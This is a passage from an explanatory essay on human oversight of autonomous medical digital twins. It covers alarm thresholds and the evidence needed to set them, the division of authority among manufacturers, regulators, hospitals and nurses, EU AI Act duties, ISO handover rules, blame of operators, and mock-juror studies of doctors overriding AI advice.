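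Trying many thresholds on the same data makes the problem worse, because one of them may look safe by luck. Suppose a designer wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 2% of silenced alarms are real. For a single threshold chosen in advance, 149 silenced alarms, none of them real, would be enough. If the designer picks the best of 59 thresholds, as in one of Syed and Yasaei's tests, the standard correction raises the number to about 350. Syed and Yasaei could almost never guarantee the 2% limit with their data.

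All these sample sizes are valid only if the decisions are independent. Thirty thousand doses given to ten patients who wear the same model of sensor provide much less evidence than thirty thousand independent doses would. A fault in one production line, like the one behind Abbott's recall, can harm many people at once after years without trouble.

Calling people in more often also carries a risk of rare disasters. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites 98 alarm-related injuries, 80 of them fatal, reported to a US hospital accreditor between January 2009 and June 2012, and suggests that the true number may be up to ten times higher. A hospital that keeps a very sensitive alarm as a precaution has to count deaths like these among the alarm's risks.

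Few hospitals can collect 235,000 comparable decisions, but they can count near misses instead. If there are 50 near misses for every disaster, a comparison needs about a fiftieth as much data. This works only when near misses and disasters have the same causes. For example, counting the overdoses that an insulin pump's hard limit blocked would not show how often a glucose sensor reads too high and makes a harmful dose look normal.

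## Who sets the threshold, and who answers for it?

The manufacturer, the regulator, the hospital and the nurse on duty can each affect when a medical twin calls for a person. If a patient comes to harm, the nurse is the easiest to blame but usually has the least say over the threshold. The relevant laws and standards cover AI systems in general, and the experiments on blame involve doctors who received advice from AI. None of this evidence comes from an autonomous digital twin in use.

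### From the factory to the bedside

Suppose the maker of the blood-pressure pump sets the intervention threshold at 4% and lets hospitals choose any value from 2% to 10%. The regulator doesn't pick a number, but asks for evidence that the range is safe. The hospital measures its nurses' error rates and chooses 3.7%. One night, a nurse with a frail patient lowers it to 2% until morning. A workable division of authority might look like this:

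| Who | What they decide | How they change it | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | How the twin estimates its chance of error, and the range of settings | Software update | Hospitals, before they install it, and the regulator if safety may be affected |
| Regulator | What evidence and safeguards the device needs | New rules, or a recall | Manufacturers and hospitals |
| Hospital | The usual setting, and who answers calls | Written decision by a named group | Everyone who answers calls |
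| Nurse on duty | A temporary setting for one patient | At the device, with a time limit | The next shift, and whoever reviews the logs |

A software update is the easiest change to miss because the setting on the screen stays the same. If the new version estimates a 3% chance of error for doses that the old one put at 5%, a nurse with a threshold of 3.7% will no longer be called about those doses.

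The time limit on the nurse's change follows a distinction between intervention and reconfiguration in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026). An intervention changes a system's behaviour temporarily, and automatic operation then resumes by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch it back. A lasting change is a reconfiguration, and it deserves more scrutiny because it affects patients the nurse has never seen.

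In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose that organisations using AI agents keep their rules for human intervention in one shared program. The program would store the thresholds, find the person who holds the right role at that moment, and choose how to contact them, such as by text message for an urgent request. This would make the rules consistent and easier to audit. But a single threshold for a whole hospital would be wrong for some wards, because the right value depends on who responds.

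Armed forces divide the authority by rank. In the United States, senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, a commander sets the weapon control status, and the crew decides whether to fire within its limits.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must build these measures into the system where feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it) to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

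- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

For the blood-pressure pump, a safe halt would mean entering a fallback mode, not simply cutting off the drug.

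The article sets no error rate or response time, so manufacturers and hospitals still have to choose the threshold. Its only numerical rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The AI Act's treatment of automation bias is modest. Awareness of the bias may not prevent it, since even the doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI did worse when its advice was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing the bias in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A manufacturer can add an on-screen warning, but only the hospital can shorten shifts or give nurses fewer patients.

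The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

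None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most medical devices with AI belong to the second group because an outside body has to assess them. The date or the duties could change again, since the Commission has proposed regulating these devices mainly under the medical-device rules and applying the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

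The Act does not cover systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military activity. An automated resuscitation system that only an army uses would therefore be exempt. If civilian ambulance crews also used it, its use would no longer be exclusively military, and Article 14 could apply. National security can be hard to separate from public security, as an article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out. A drone patrolling a border might serve both.

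### Recording a handover

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024), a voluntary specification, describes transfers of control in more detail and divides them into two parts. In disengagement, one controller releases the "control points", such as switches or software functions. In engagement, another controller takes them over and may confirm the takeover.

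Suppose the pump releases control of the dose at 02:10:00 and the nurse confirms at 02:10:40. Nobody controls the dose for those 40 seconds. A safer design would keep the pump on its fallback dose until the nurse confirmed, and would log both times. The specification also separates taking control from using it. After confirming, the nurse might need another 35 seconds to understand the problem and choose a dose, so an investigator shouldn't assume that the nurse could have acted at once.

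The specification has designers estimate the time, energy and side effects of a transfer, which play much the same role as c in the threshold formula. It also counts any uncertain state as unsafe, so a pump that has lost its pressure sensor counts as unsafe even if the patient is fine. But the specification does not assume who or what should be in control, so a hospital still has to decide.

### The person nearest the accident

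A clear record of who was in charge can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame despite having had little control.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that blaming human error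 hid the decisions of others, including the designers of the control room and managers who had left a recurring fault unfixed.

A twin could put a nurse in the same position. In the earlier example, the alarm sounded 20 seconds too late for the nurse to prevent dangerously low blood pressure. If a hospital named the nurse as the responsible overseer, it could blame the nurse for harm that the nurse could not have prevented.

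The best reply is that it can be fair to hold someone responsible if they have clear duties and real power to carry them out. Anaesthetists answer for their patients although they didn't build the machines, because they know the patient, can see what is happening and can take over. People would also have less reason to respond to an alarm if nobody answered for ignoring it. On this view, a nurse should answer for harm that a competent nurse with the same information, time and authority could have prevented. The hospital should answer for understaffing and the threshold it chose, and the manufacturer for a misleading display.

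This rule is better than blaming the overseer for everything or excusing them completely. Article 26 supports part of it by requiring that overseers have competence and authority. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 explicitly requires that they have enough time to respond, although a court might read that into "necessary support". Dividing responsibility also lets each party blame the others, so somebody should record who chose each setting and on what evidence.

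Research on medical twins has focused more on privacy and security than on accountability or human oversight. *A survey on ethical digital twins in healthcare* (Maung, Richard and Pan, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of ethical, legal and social issues. Privacy and security came up in 70 of them, accountability in 34, and autonomy, which included human oversight, in 25.

### How mock jurors judge an override

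In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested whether overriding an AI makes a doctor look more or less careful. They recruited 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

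Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
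|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed AI, standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed AI, unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Overrode AI, standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Overrode AI, unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| *Average gain from following AI* | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| *Average gain from standard dose* | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' ratings, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

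Every group rated doctors higher on average for following the AI. Doctors who gave the standard dose instead of an unusual one the AI recommended gained no clear protection, even though they had done what most doctors do. The advantage of following the AI was much smaller among Americans in 2023 than in 2020. Attitudes may have changed, but the two studies also recruited people through different companies.

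Participants rated short written cases rather than reaching verdicts. They heard no opposing experts and did not discuss the case with other jurors. They never read about an override that saved a patient, though such a case would be unlikely to reach a court. The doctors had time to think, so the results may not apply to a nurse who fails to stop a pump within 30 seconds.

### Thresholds shaped by fear

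If clinicians expect more blame for overriding a machine than for following it, they may wait until they are surer that it is wrong. If wrongly changing a dose does as much harm as wrongly leaving it alone, a nurse who cares only about the patient should override when the twin's dose is more likely than not to be wrong, a personal threshold of 50%. But if the nurse also dreads being blamed for a mistaken override as much as the harm itself, and expects no blame for following the twin, a mistaken override counts double and the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. The nurse then misses more of the twin's errors but overrides fewer of its correct doses.

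Fear of blame can also lower the threshold. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and its safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges when Elish was writing. A nurse who remembers that case might fear blame only for failing to act. The nurse's personal threshold would then fall to 33%, and the nurse would interfere with more correct actions. The juror experiments did not test whether clinicians act on such fears, so the size of either effect is unknown.

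Manufacturers also have reason to avoid blame, and a low threshold helps them do it. In the threshold formula, (s + c/L)/(1 − m + s), the spoiled actions (s) and the burden of interrupting someone (c) fall on the hospital and its patients. A manufacturer that ignored both would set the threshold at zero and call a person about everything. Its logs would then record an alarm before every accident. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't set the threshold alone, and a regulator should ask for evidence on needless calls as well as missed errors.

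### What an override can show

Cheng and Cheng suggest adjusting the rules based on experience. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, the software might safely take them without approval, while frequent overrides might call for tighter limits or a better model. Both inferences can be wrong. For example, a nurse may approve every action because she has checked each one and the twin made no mistakes, or because she isn't looking, and the record would be the same.

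An override also does not prove that the machine was wrong. When a nurse replaces the twin's dose, nobody observes what that dose would have done. If the patient recovers, the twin's dose might have worked just as well. Vallée (2026), in *From digital twins to clinically trustworthy twins*, explains that claims about what would have happened under a different treatment are causal and need explicit assumptions, for example about why some patients received one treatment and not another. Nurses probably override more often when patients are very ill, so comparing those patients with the rest could make sound overrides look harmful.

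Suppose the log shows that nurses overrode 10% of the actions they reviewed. If they perform like the careful reviewer, who corrects 80% of wrong actions and wrongly overrides 2% of right ones, about 10% of the twin's actions were wrong. If they perform like the hurried reviewer, who wrongly overrides 10% of right actions, the twin may have made no errors. The same log would support lowering the threshold in one case and raising it in the other.

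To tell these cases apart, a hospital could ask experts to compare the two doses without knowing which one came from the twin or how the patient fared. It could also vary the threshold at random, for example using 3% in some weeks and 5% in others, and compare patients' outcomes. That would give the most direct evidence about the threshold, but it would require a large number of decisions if serious harm is rare.

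The log of overrides also leaves out actions the twin took without calling anyone, so experts should check a random sample of those too. Finding no errors in 300 would suggest that fewer than about 1% of all such actions were wrong, provided the experts would have recognised an error.

If nurses often answer hand-backs after the time budget has run out, the device needs an earlier alarm or a better fallback mode. If they answer in time but rarely change anything, the threshold may be too low, or they may be accepting whatever the twin proposes.

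Before making a lasting change, the hospital can replay old records with the new setting. Herrmann describes a factory operator who raises the limit for a pump's failure alarm and then checks whether past warnings that proved correct would still have sounded. This protects against missing known failures, but not against missing those that nobody noticed.

All of this takes more data than the law requires hospitals to keep. If nurses override a device once a week, its logs will contain 26 overrides after six months. If experts judged half of those correct, the true share of correct overrides could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A hospital would need to keep its logs for longer, where privacy law allows, or pool them with those of other hospitals that use the same version of the software.
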